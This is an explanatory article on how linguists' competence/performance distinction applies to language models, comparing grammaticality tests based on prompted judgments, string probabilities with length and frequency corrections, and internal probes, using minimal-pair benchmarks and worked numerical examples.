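# Performance and competence in language models: explicit judgments, string probabilities and internal probes compared

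## What do competence and performance mean for a language model?

In linguistics, competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is what the speaker does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky set out the distinction in 1965 with human speakers in mind. Researchers now apply it to language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that answers a question about grammar wrongly may lack the grammatical knowledge, or it may have that knowledge but fail at another part of the task, such as understanding the question.

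Researchers test a language model's competence by prompting it for a judgment, comparing the probabilities it assigns to sentences, or training a small classifier on the numbers it computes internally. These tests often give different results for the same model.

### Knowledge of a language and its use

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". For him, linguistic theory describes an idealized speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by distraction, limited memory or slips of the tongue. Real speech is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan in mid-sentence, so the linguist has to infer the underlying system of rules from imperfect evidence. Chomsky remarked that a child learning the language faces the same problem.

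A tired speaker might say "The key to the cabinets are on the table", although the singular subject "key" requires "is". If asked a minute later whether the sentence was right, the speaker would probably correct it. The slip is an error of performance, and the correction is evidence that the speaker knew the rule all along.

Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*, produced such slips in the laboratory. Forty students heard the beginnings of sentences, read out quickly, and had to repeat and finish each one as fast as they could. Among the answers whose verbs showed number, 737 agreed with the subject and 63 did not. Fifty of the 63 errors came after beginnings like "The key to the cabinets", where a plural noun stands between a singular subject and its verb. Seven came after the reverse, "The keys to the cabinet", and six came after beginnings where both nouns had the same number.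 Longer beginnings such as "The key to the ornate Victorian cabinets" produced no more errors than the short versions, with 25 each. That counts against the old idea that speakers simply forget, over a long phrase, whether the subject was singular.

The students got more than nine verbs in ten right, which suggests that they knew the rule. They could instead have followed a different rule, under which a verb may agree with the nearest noun. But Bock and Miller pointed out that such a rule doesn't explain why plural nouns cause more trouble than singular ones, and it fits the count of fifty against seven badly. Even in this simple case, the claim that an error is "only performance" is an inference that needs its own evidence.

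Much of that evidence comes from judgments, in which a linguist shows a native speaker a sentence and asks whether it sounds right. Recordings and texts are not enough on their own, because they do not mark which sentences were mistakes and they omit most of the sentences a theory makes predictions about. Chomsky held that no known procedure could extract competence mechanically from the data, and that linguists still had to check any grammar or test against the native speaker's intuition.

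Linguists use judgments as evidence of competence while knowing that giving a judgment is itself performance, which takes attention and memory and can go wrong. Chomsky warned that speakers' reports about their own competence "may be in error", and gave examples of knowledge that speakers cannot immediately get at. "Flying planes can be dangerous" can mean that the planes are dangerous or that flying them is, but in a suitable context a listener will take it in only one sense and may reject the other as forced. "I had a book stolen" has at least three readings: someone stole my book, I hired someone to steal one, or I had almost succeeded in stealing one myself. Few people notice all three until they see longer sentences that bring each one out.

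### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. It predicts the next token using its parameters, a large set of numbers fixed by training on a body of text (Hao, 2025, *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*). Training gradually adjusts these numbers so that the tokens that actually come next in the text receive higher probability. The 25 models examined in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) have between 14 million and 14 billion parameters.

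The text a language model is trained on is a record of performance, so it includes its writers' slips. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, note that sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table" are common there. Nothing in the data labels them as errors. If a model does separate grammar from the other influences on what people write, it has to do so from text that mixes them.

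The model's layers lie between the input and the prediction. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer then computes a new vector for every token from the vectors of the layer below. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states in many papers. In most current models, a token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. Within a sentence, only the vector of the last token, usually the full stop, can therefore carry information about the whole sentence, so researchers often use it to represent the sentence.

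At the top, the model computes one score for each token in its vocabulary. The technical name for such a score is a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token i) = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score of j) over all tokens j

If a vocabulary had just three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the formula would give them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, the probability of "The keys are" is the probability of "The", times the probability of "keys" after "The", times the probability of "are" after "The keys".

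The formula never returns exactly zero, so every string gets some probability, including ungrammatical ones. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the ideal grammar of some linguistic theories, which would give ungrammatical strings a probability of zero. They don't consider this a defect, because a usable model must handle sentences with errors.

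A model writes text by choosing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the string and starting again. It answers a question in the same way, by continuing the text that contains the question. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers train an instruction-tuned model further to follow requests. The two kinds can come from the same family, as did the older OpenAI models compared in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023). One was essentially a plain text predictor, another had extra training on examples, and a third had also gone through reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal steers the model's outputs.

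If we apply Chomsky's distinction to a language model, performance is what the model outputs for a particular input, and competence would be whatever knowledge of the language its parameters hold. A model does not get tired or distracted. Its parameters stay fixed after training, and in principle the same input gives the same probabilities every time. The factors that can keep its performance from reflecting its competence lie mostly in the task, such as an instruction to follow, a technical term to interpret or an unusual subject.

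*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes formal competence, which is knowledge of linguistic rules, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. A model may write grammatically flawless sentences that are factually wrong. The tests compared here mostly concern formal competence.

### Grammatical, acceptable and likely

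A sentence is grammatical if it conforms to the rules of the language, and acceptable if it seems good to someone judging it. Chomsky placed grammaticality with competence and acceptability with performance, since grammar is only one of several things that make a sentence acceptable. A third property, likelihood, is how probable the sentence is to appear in real text. The three are usually correlated, which makes them easy to confuse.

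A sentence can be grammatical and still unacceptable. Chomsky gives the example of a sentence that begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" and ends by calling this man a friend. The students recognized a boy, the boy pointed out a man, and the man is the speaker's friend. Each relative clause follows the ordinary rules, but one sits inside the other, and most readers lose track of the meaning. Chomsky attributed the difficulty to memory limits and argued that no particular rule of grammar could exclude such sentences.

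The sentence about the key and the cabinets, by contrast, is ungrammatical but can pass as acceptable if one reads quickly. Bock and Miller cite earlier experiments in which English readers and listeners reacted little to agreement errors compared with oddities of meaning. The sentence is also fairly likely. Wang and colleagues compare it with a longer sentence about a key too rusted to go into the keyhole. The longer sentence is grammatical, but people would almost certainly use it less often.

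The best-known sentence that is grammatical but unlikely is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which Chomsky made up in 1957. It is nonsense, and people had little reason to say it before linguists began quoting it. Still, English speakers hear it as well formed, unlike "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Sprouse et al. write that people read the reversed string in a flat voice, like a list, and have trouble remembering it even after several repetitions. Chomsky argued that probability cannot explain the contrast if both strings are vanishingly rare.

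The argument fails for this pair, as Sprouse et al. acknowledge. When probabilities are estimated from the frequencies of three-word sequences, the reversed string is about 38 times less probable than the original. Futrell (2026) reports a similar result for a less famous string, "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily". GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gives it about eight times the probability of the same words in reverse.

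But other pairs support the general point. Futrell also compares "The ancient crustaceans expired", which is grammatical and easy to understand, with "Snails died the old", which is neither. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical string about 64 times more probability. The grammatical sentence uses rarer words, and their rarity seems to outweigh the grammar here.

### Minimal pairs

The usual remedy is to compare the two sentences of a minimal pair, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, which differ in a single targeted respect, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The sentences share their length, their topic and nearly all their words, so if the first gets the better score, the grammatical contrast is a reasonable explanation.

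Hu and colleagues make the idea more exact with two conditions. The bad sentence must be recognizable as a failed attempt to express the good sentence's message, and the two must differ by a single error. They illustrate this with the eight strings that combine "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". Pairing each of these with the ungrammatical strings that differ from it by one word gives seven minimal pairs.

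However, even when two strings differ by only one word, their meanings can still affect their probabilities. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". Hu and colleagues attribute this to what the strings are about, since people on Earth mostly write about one moon, and "The moon emerge" is close to a very ordinary sentence. The choice of which word to change therefore matters. Futrell's minimal pair changes the subject, from "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" to "The key to the cabinets are rusty", and the grammatical version is about 3.25 times more probable. Changing only the verb instead would alter the message less.

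### One pair, three readings

"The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is" make such a pair, and all three methods can use it.

To test string probability, a researcher gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether it assigns "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word. To get an explicit judgment, the researcher puts both versions into a prompt and asks which is the better English sentence. To use a probe, the researcher runs each version through the model and passes the activations at its last token to a small classifier trained on other sentences to tell good ones from bad ones.

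The three readings can give very different scores, even though they depend on the same parameters. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) compared them on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen-7B, using a base version and a chat-tuned version of each. On minimal pairs testing syntax, the probes reached 97%. Showing the models both sentences and asking which was better gave 56.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. String probability scored in between. The scales are not identical, because He and colleagues corrected the probe's score for what a classifier can achieve on random vectors, but scoring alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

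Researchers disagree about which of these numbers, if any, describes the models' competence. Hu and Levy suggest string probabilities as a possible basis for it, while He and colleagues look to the activations. Others have used Chomsky's distinction to dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistics, as Millière notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024).

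## How does string probability test a model's grammar?

In a string-probability test, a model passes a minimal pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The share of pairs it passes is its pairwise accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

### Scoring a sentence

A sentence's probability is a product of numbers below 1, one for each token, so it soon becomes tiny. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

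log P(w1, w2, ..., wn) = log P(w1) + log P(w2 | w1) + ... + log P(wn | w1, ..., wn−1)

The upright bar means "given", so the second term is the log probability of the second word after the first. The sum follows from the chain rule of probability. The log of a number below 1 is negative, so the sentence with the total closer to zero is more probable.

The table below applies the rule to "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" and to the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". The probabilities are invented, each word counts as one token, and the full stop is left out.

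| Word | Probability in the good sentence | Probability in the bad sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| keys | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| to | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| the | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| cabinet | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| are / is | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| rusty | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Sum of natural logs | −28.4 | −29.1 |

The first five words add the same amount to both totals, so only the last two affect the comparison. "Are" is four times as probable as "is", but "rusty" is only half as probable after "are" as after "is". Overall, the grammatical sentence is twice as probable.

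A researcher could also stop at the verb, the critical word, and compare only 0.12 with 0.03. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) describes this option for simple agreement. It prevents later words from affecting the comparison. If "rusty" had a probability of 0.005 after "is", the whole-sentence score in the example would favor the bad sentence, but the critical-word scores would not change.

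However, some contrasts can't be tested by comparing a single word. Words such as "ever" and "any" normally need a negative word earlier in the sentence, so "No students have ever complained" is grammatical but "Most students have ever complained" is not. The sentences differ in their first word, but the error only appears at "ever". Comparing "No" with "Most" would only show which of them begins more sentences. Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of complete sentences, which works for both kinds of contrast.

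The chain rule suits models that read from left to right. Masked models, such as Google's BERT from 2018, learn to fill in a hidden token using the words on both sides of it. To score a sentence with such a model, researchers hide each token in turn, note the log probability the model gives to the right token, and add up the results:

pseudo-log-likelihood = sum over all positions i of log P(wi | all the other words)

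The total is called "pseudo" because it is not the log of a true probability for the sentence. Each word in "Burkina Faso" is almost certain given the other, so the phrase gets nearly the highest possible score, even though few sentences contain it. Long words that the model splits into several tokens can also get inflated scores, because the visible tokens make the hidden one easy to predict. Researchers can still use these scores to compare the two sentences of a pair.

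### From agreement to BLiMP

In an influential early study in 2016, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg tested whether LSTMs could identify which verb form agreed with the subject in sentences from Wikipedia. LSTMs are a type of neural network that was widely used before today's models.

Two years later, Marvin and Linzen extended the approach, now called targeted syntactic evaluation, to more constructions. They wrote templates that generate many pairs of the same kind. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020), which reuses ten of their tasks, gives "The cat walks" and "The cat walk" as the simplest case. A harder pair is "The cat next to the boys jumps" and "The cat next to the boys jump", where a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would fail.

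In 2020 Warstadt and colleagues released BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which has 67 sets of about 1,000 English sentence pairs, each set targeting one contrast. The sets cover agreement as well as rules that few speakers could state, such as the one that makes "What did you eat fish and?" ungrammatical. Because the sentences were generated from templates, some describe implausible events.

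On English sets of this kind, Hu and colleagues found accuracies of around 80% for both GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a far larger model from 2024. Scores in other languages vary more. Wang and colleagues tested four models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, also from 2024, on Dutch and Chinese pairs. Using average log probability per token, they found accuracies of 75% to 86% in Dutch but only 59% to 65% in Chinese. Newer models may do better, but these four look competent on the Dutch set and not much better than guessing on the Chinese one, so a single accuracy figure means little unless the language and the pairs are specified.

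A model can also pass two pairs by very different margins. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports how strongly GPT-2 favors the correct verb in several constructions. The margin was larger when a noun between the subject and verb had the same number as the subject. Adverbs had little effect, even when they put the verb just as far from the subject, so distance matters less than the kind of word in between. Both results resemble those of Bock and Miller, whose students made more agreement errors after plural nouns but not after longer phrases. Unlike the students, GPT-2 did better with plural subjects regardless of what came between the subject and verb.

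### Why a shared meaning cancels out

Researchers used minimal pairs for years with only a brief, informal justification. Hu and colleagues supply a formal one, based on assumptions about how text comes about. In their account, a writer begins with a message and then puts it into words, either following the grammar or making an error. The probability of a string adds up all the ways in which it could have arisen:

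P(s) = sum over all m and g of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here s is the string and m is a message. g is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if the writer makes an error.

They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording. Because a meaning can often be worded in several ways, they treat the choice of wording as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages. They also assume that errors are rare, with a small probability ε that varies much less between messages than the messages' own probabilities do. An error usually leaves the string close to what the writer intended, and two errors are much less likely than one. If K different errors are possible at each step, a particular string with one error gets roughly ε/K of the message's probability.

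These assumptions won't hold for every sentence. Hu and colleagues note that writers may make mistakes more often in sentences with three nested clauses. The errors that Bock and Miller provoked suggest that the same is true when a plural noun comes before the verb.

A further assumption is that the bad sentence isn't one error away from a different, much more common message. "The moon emerge" breaks this assumption when paired with "The moons emerge", since most readers would take it for a slip in writing "The moon emerges". Hu and colleagues nevertheless count the two as a minimal pair in their toy example. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, which requires the bad sentence to be almost certainly an attempt at the good sentence's message.

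When the assumptions do hold, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair are approximately:

P(good sentence) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(bad sentence) ≈ (ε / K) × P(m)

Dividing the first by the second removes P(m) and leaves (1 − ε) × K / ε, which depends only on how often writers make the error. A well-matched pair therefore isolates the contribution of grammar, even though each probability mixes grammar with meaning. A model's margin should also be smaller where writers make the error more often, which may partly explain why GPT-2's preference for the correct verb shrinks after a noun of the other number.

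Suppose one message has a probability of one in a billion, another has a probability of one in ten trillion, and writers make errors 1% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that each message has only one possible error.

| Message | Good sentence | Bad sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Common (probability 1e-9) | 9.9e-10 | 1e-11 |
| Rare (probability 1e-13) | 9.9e-14 | 1e-15 |

Within each row, the good sentence is 99 times as probable as the bad one, so the model ranks both pairs correctly. But the bad sentence about the common message is about 100 times as probable as the good sentence about the rare one, so no cutoff could accept both good sentences and reject both bad ones. The usual measure of this separation is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good sentence outscores a randomly chosen bad one from either pair. The good sentence is more probable in three of the four possible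 combinations, so the AUC is 0.75, while the pairwise accuracy is 100%.

Levy, Kim and Fox (2025) give a real example of this, comparing the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are on the table" with the longer, grammatical sentence about the rusted key. GPT-2's probabilities for the two differ by a factor of 146 trillion. Wang and colleagues say the difference favors the grammatical sentence, but they cite it to argue that models do not always favor grammatical sentences, so they have probably reversed its direction.

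A rough calculation supports the opposite direction. Both sentences start with "The key to the cabinets". If the long sentence were 146 trillion times more probable, the rest of the short, ungrammatical one ("are on the table" and the full stop) would have a geometric average probability below 0.0015 per token, even if GPT-2 were certain of every later word in the long sentence. That is implausibly low for such an ordinary phrase. The ungrammatical sentence is almost certainly more probable, because it is short and its message is common.

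Pairs that look controlled can have the same problem. Hu and colleagues give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". They differ by one word, and only the first is grammatical. However, "he" is far more common than "Cordelia", so a model may give the second sentence a higher probability even if it has learned how reflexive pronouns work. A benchmark full of such pairs would underestimate the model's grammatical knowledge.

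### Testing the theory

The theory makes three predictions, which Hu and colleagues tested on about 280,000 sentence pairs. They used four base models: GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English, and Chinese versions of GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for Chinese.

First, the log probabilities of the good and bad sentences should be correlated across pairs, because both depend on the message the pair shares. If probability depended on grammar alone, all bad sentences would get roughly the same, near-zero probability. The correlation should also weaken as the two sentences of a pair differ more in meaning. To measure this difference, Hu and colleagues used a separate model to turn each sentence into a vector meant to capture its meaning. They computed the cosine distance within each pair, which grows with the angle between the two vectors, and sorted the pairs by this distance into ten groups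 of equal size.

The test sets included 67,000 English pairs with implausible meanings, because the theory requires the two sentences in a pair to share a message but doesn't require the message to be common. Hu and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the probabilities of the paired sentences across models, test sets and both languages, and it generally declined as the distance in meaning grew. This is good evidence that probability does not depend on grammar alone. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because two sentences that share nearly all their words would get similar probabilities even from a model based only on word frequency. Pairs that are further apart in meaning probably also share fewer words, which could explain the decline.

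The second prediction concerns human judgments. Hu and colleagues assume that a sentence's acceptability depends on how plausible its message is and how many errors it contains. Subtracting the bad sentence's rating from the good sentence's rating cancels the effect of the message, just as it does with log probabilities. The model's difference should therefore be larger for pairs in which people see a larger difference, and this link should also weaken as the two sentences become less well matched.

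For this test, Hu and colleagues used existing ratings on a seven-point scale. The English sentences came from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and the Chinese ones from a syntax textbook. Linguists had not always matched the wording of their examples closely. One English pair combined a sentence about apples falling a short way with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues therefore dropped roughly the quarter of pairs whose wording was least similar.

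The differences in log probability correlated with the differences in ratings in both languages. In English, the correlation was weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning, as predicted, but there was no clear sign of this in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in how well they matched, that Chinese speakers may weigh different factors, or that the model measuring meaning was worse. The Chinese set was also small, with 213 pairs before filtering, compared with 1,883 in English. Even so, this test is more demanding than the first, since similar wording alone wouldn't make a model's probabilities match people's judgments of which errors are worse.

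The third prediction is that probability will separate good sentences from bad ones poorly once they are pooled. According to the theory, a good sentence outranks a bad one unless its message is rarer by more than a factor of about K/ε, which is 100 in the worked example, but messages differ in probability by far more than that. In a pool of minimal pairs, the AUC should still be above 0.5, because the good and bad sentences carry the same range of messages. In other pools, the bad sentences could outrank the good ones most of the time if they happen to be about more ordinary things.

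Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences of five English test sets and scored them in five ways, some of which corrected for length or word frequency. The AUC for separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences never exceeded 0.75, although the same models had ranked about 80% of the minimal pairs correctly. Chomsky expected something similar in 1957, when he wrote that ranking sequences by their statistical closeness to English would scatter grammatical and ungrammatical ones throughout the list.

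Critics of the method had already pointed to this overlap. Leivada, Dentella and Günther argued in 2024 that if probability revealed grammaticality, some threshold should divide good sentences from bad. They added that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, so a model that needs the comparison already differs from people. Hu and colleagues reply that a test should suit the system it examines, and that language models learn to predict text, which depends on meaning as well as grammar. Both sides expect the overlap, so finding it does not show which side is right. The theory shows that a model could still know the grammar even if its probabilities separate good sentences from bad ones poorly, but evidence that it does know the grammar has to come from the pairs.

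No threshold on raw probability can separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings, even in principle. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so at most a million strings can each have a probability of one in a million or higher. But there are infinitely many grammatical sentences, because they have no maximum length. For any ungrammatical string, nearly all grammatical sentences must therefore be less probable. Futrell also concludes that no global probability threshold works.

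Hu and colleagues find it puzzling that models separate grammatical and ungrammatical sentences so poorly when almost everything they write is grammatical. The worked example suggests how both can be true. Errors make up only 1% of its text, so a model that reproduced those probabilities would write grammatically 99% of the time, even though it would give one of the ungrammatical sentences a higher probability than one of the grammatical ones. How often a model writes grammatically depends on the total probability of all grammatical sentences, whereas the AUC weights every test sentence equally, including those the model would almost never produce.

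## What besides grammar changes a string's probability?

A language model learns to predict text, so anything that affects what people write can affect a string's probability. Length, vocabulary and subject matter often affect it more than a grammatical error does. Researchers either correct for these influences with a formula or choose sentences in which they cancel out.

### Length and word frequency

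Longer sentences tend to be less probable. If each token has a probability of 0.01, ten more tokens make a sentence 10^20 times less probable, even if its grammar is perfect. Rare words also lower a sentence's probability, as in "The ancient crustaceans expired". Length and word frequency have much less effect on people's judgments of acceptability.

The simplest correction divides the log probability by the number of tokens, N:

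mean log probability = log P(s) / N

*A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) uses this score because the two sentences in a pair can differ in length.

A second formula, the syntactic log-odds ratio or SLOR, also corrects for word frequency. It uses each token's unigram probability, which is the token's share of all the tokens in a large body of text. If U(s) is the sum of the logs of these probabilities for a sentence, then:

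SLOR = (log P(s) − U(s)) / N

A rare word lowers both log P(s) and U(s), so subtracting U(s) from log P(s) removes some of the penalty for using it. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR measures how much more probable, on average, the context makes each token than its overall frequency would suggest.

These formulas treat all models alike. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, instead fit the correction to each model:

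fitted score = (log P(s) − β × U(s) + γ) / N

Here β sets the strength of the frequency correction. γ adjusts the length correction and matters most for short sentences, because the formula divides it by N. Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 gives SLOR. Tjuatja and colleagues find the best values for a model by using linear regression to predict people's acceptability ratings.

The table below compares a short grammatical sentence with a longer ungrammatical one. The log probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token. The fitted score uses β = 0.65 and γ = 11.6, roughly the values for Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters.

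| | The old snails died | The key to the cabinets are on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (N) | 4 | 9 |
| Log probability | −30 | −42 |
| Unigram log probability (U) | −34 | −54 |
| Mean log probability | −7.50 | −4.67 |
| SLOR | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Fitted score | 0.93 | 0.52 |

The grammatical sentence has the higher log probability, mainly because it is short. When log probability is divided by length, the ungrammatical sentence scores higher. It still does under SLOR, though by a smaller margin. Under the fitted score, the grammatical sentence scores higher again.

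Tjuatja and colleagues tested the formulas on 1,450 English sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, using models from the Pythia and OPT families. For the two largest Pythia models, the fitted score correlated at about 0.66 with people's ratings, about 0.17 higher than SLOR and 0.33 higher than the uncorrected log probability. The practical ceiling was 0.86, the correlation between the ratings of two randomly chosen groups of people.

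Most of the improvement over SLOR came from γ. It was positive for every model, which means dividing by length favors long sentences too much. One likely reason is that a model has little context for the first few words of a sentence, and these words make up a larger share of a short sentence.

The best value of β was below 1 for every model, so SLOR also overcorrects for word frequency. The best value fell from 0.89 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.65 for the largest. Tjuatja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at predicting rare words from context. The name of a chemical compound, for example, is rare in general but much less surprising in a scientific article. The researchers checked this on about 100 million tokens of text that the Pythia models had not trained on. The models whose predictions depended less on a token's overall frequency generally had lower values of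 β and matched human ratings better.

The fitted score helps predict ratings, but it doesn't measure grammatical knowledge directly, because two of its parameters come from the human judgments it is meant to predict. Tjuatja and colleagues reduced the risk of inflated results by testing each formula on sentences left out of the fitting. They also restricted the data to pairs matched for plausibility, so their results don't show how well the formulas handle differences in meaning.

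Those differences seem to matter a great deal. Hu and colleagues tried five scores on pooled sentences, and the two that worked best, mean log probability and SLOR, still left a large overlap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

### Plausibility and word association

Kauf and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models tend to give "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences are grammatical, so the difference comes from what the models have learned about teachers and laptops. Wang and colleagues note that string probabilities often separate plausible from implausible sentences better than grammatical from ungrammatical ones.

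But a high probability doesn't always mean that a sentence makes sense. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give unlikely events a higher probability than impossible ones. In some conditions, all the models tested did worse than chance, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The models gave "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "by the explorer". An explorer could write a ticket, but the word "brake" is more closely associated with cars.

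SLOR can't remove this effect because it adjusts for unigram probabilities, which ignore context. It corrects for how common the word "brake" is, but not for "brake" being more likely after "car".

### How the model splits words

A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may keep a common word whole and break a rare one into several pieces. Any score that divides by the number of tokens, N, therefore depends partly on the tokenizer, as *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) points out. For this reason, that study used log probabilities without dividing them by N. It found no systematic link between a sentence's token count and whether models preferred it.

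The way a tokenizer splits sentences can reverse a result, as in a test of Japanese grammar. Japanese speakers can state their own feelings directly, but they normally have to mark statements about other people's feelings as inferences or reports. *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar* (2025) tested this rule using perplexity, a version of mean log probability in which lower numbers mean more predictable text. When the tokenizer split the sentences inconsistently, the models' perplexities did not match the rule. When the splits were uniformly good or uniformly bad, the grammatical sentences had lower perplexity. A researcher who saw only the first result might have wrongly concluded that the models had not learned the rule.

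Tokenization is a smaller problem. A tokenizer can usually divide a string in several ways, but researchers normally score only the default split and ignore the probability of the others. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) reports gaps of about 1% to 2% for tweets, transcribed speech, Basque and Urdu. The default split captures less of the probability when words are rare or complex. Most of this gap should cancel in a minimal pair, because the two sentences share nearly all their words.

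### The text before the sentence

Most grammar tests present each sentence alone, although models train on long passages. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022), in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, placed up to 1,000 tokens of other text before both sentences of a pair. They tested GPT-2 and five OPT models on BLiMP and on SyntaxGym, a smaller set of handwritten tests.

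Placing Wikipedia text before the test sentences had no significant effect on accuracy. Grammatical sentences from the same test raised it by up to 20 percentage points, while ungrammatical ones lowered it much more. After more than 700 tokens of these ungrammatical sentences, the accuracy of the largest model, OPT 6.7B, fell by over 70 points, to far below chance. Ungrammatical sentences from other tests lowered its accuracy by at most about 20 points.

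Shared vocabulary and simple similarities in structure explained little of the fall in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues attribute it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without further training. The model's parameters did not change during the test, so it lost no grammatical knowledge. The fall may be evidence of that knowledge, because a model has to detect what the errors have in common before it can continue the pattern.

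In Hu and colleagues' theory, the good sentence is (1 − ε) × K / ε times as probable as the bad one, where ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of kinds of error that could occur. This suggests why the type of error matters. Suppose the preceding text raises ε to 0.9. If the errors could be of 20 kinds, the good sentence is still about twice as probable as the bad one, but if they are all of one kind, the bad sentence is nine times as probable as the good one.

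Context also changes human judgments. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) describes two earlier studies in which people rated bad sentences higher and good ones lower when the sentences appeared in context.

### Several wordings of one answer

Different strings compete for probability, even when they mean the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the right answer, but a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. This leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so a wrong option with a more common name may score higher. Similarly, when the question is which North American nation is the most populous, GPT-3, an OpenAI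 model from 2020, gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by comparing an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral prompt:

corrected score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral prompt)

For "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is just "because". An answer scores well if it is much more probable after the full prompt than after the neutral one. SLOR makes a similar comparison but uses overall word frequencies as its baseline.

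The correction improved many results but made some worse. The table gives the percent accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on four multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Probability | Mean log probability | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

No score is best on all four tests, and on two of them the choice of score changes accuracy by more than 20 points, so the same model could look strong or weak depending on the score used. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) still lists surface form competition as a critical concern for probability-based tests.

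Probability is split among different wordings of the same message. "Sam gave presents to the children" may have a low probability partly because "Sam gave the children presents" is available. This split can also affect explicit judgments, if researchers measure only the probability of "Yes" but the model puts some of the probability of a positive answer on "Correct" or "It is".

### What a minimal pair controls

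A good minimal pair removes most of these influences without a formula because its two sentences match in length, context, message and nearly all their words. Both also use the same construction, so competing wordings should affect them about equally.

A minimal pair does not control for the frequency of the word that changes. Suppose a model has learned nothing about agreement and always gives "is" a higher probability than "are". It will prefer "The keys to the cabinet is rusty", which is wrong, and "The key to the cabinets is rusty", which is right. It would score 100% on a test with only singular subjects and 50% on a balanced test. SyntaxGym is stricter because it groups two to four versions of a sentence and requires several comparisons to come out right, which this model could not do.

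The tokenizer can still distort the comparison if it splits the changed word differently in the two sentences. The change can also alter the message, as when "moons" replaces "moon".

Comparing two sentences cancels only those influences that change both log probabilities by the same amount. Li and Kim note that it is still largely unclear how factors such as plausibility interact with grammaticality, even in minimal pairs that control for them. An absurd subject, for example, might make a model less certain about every later word and so shrink the gap between "is" and "are".

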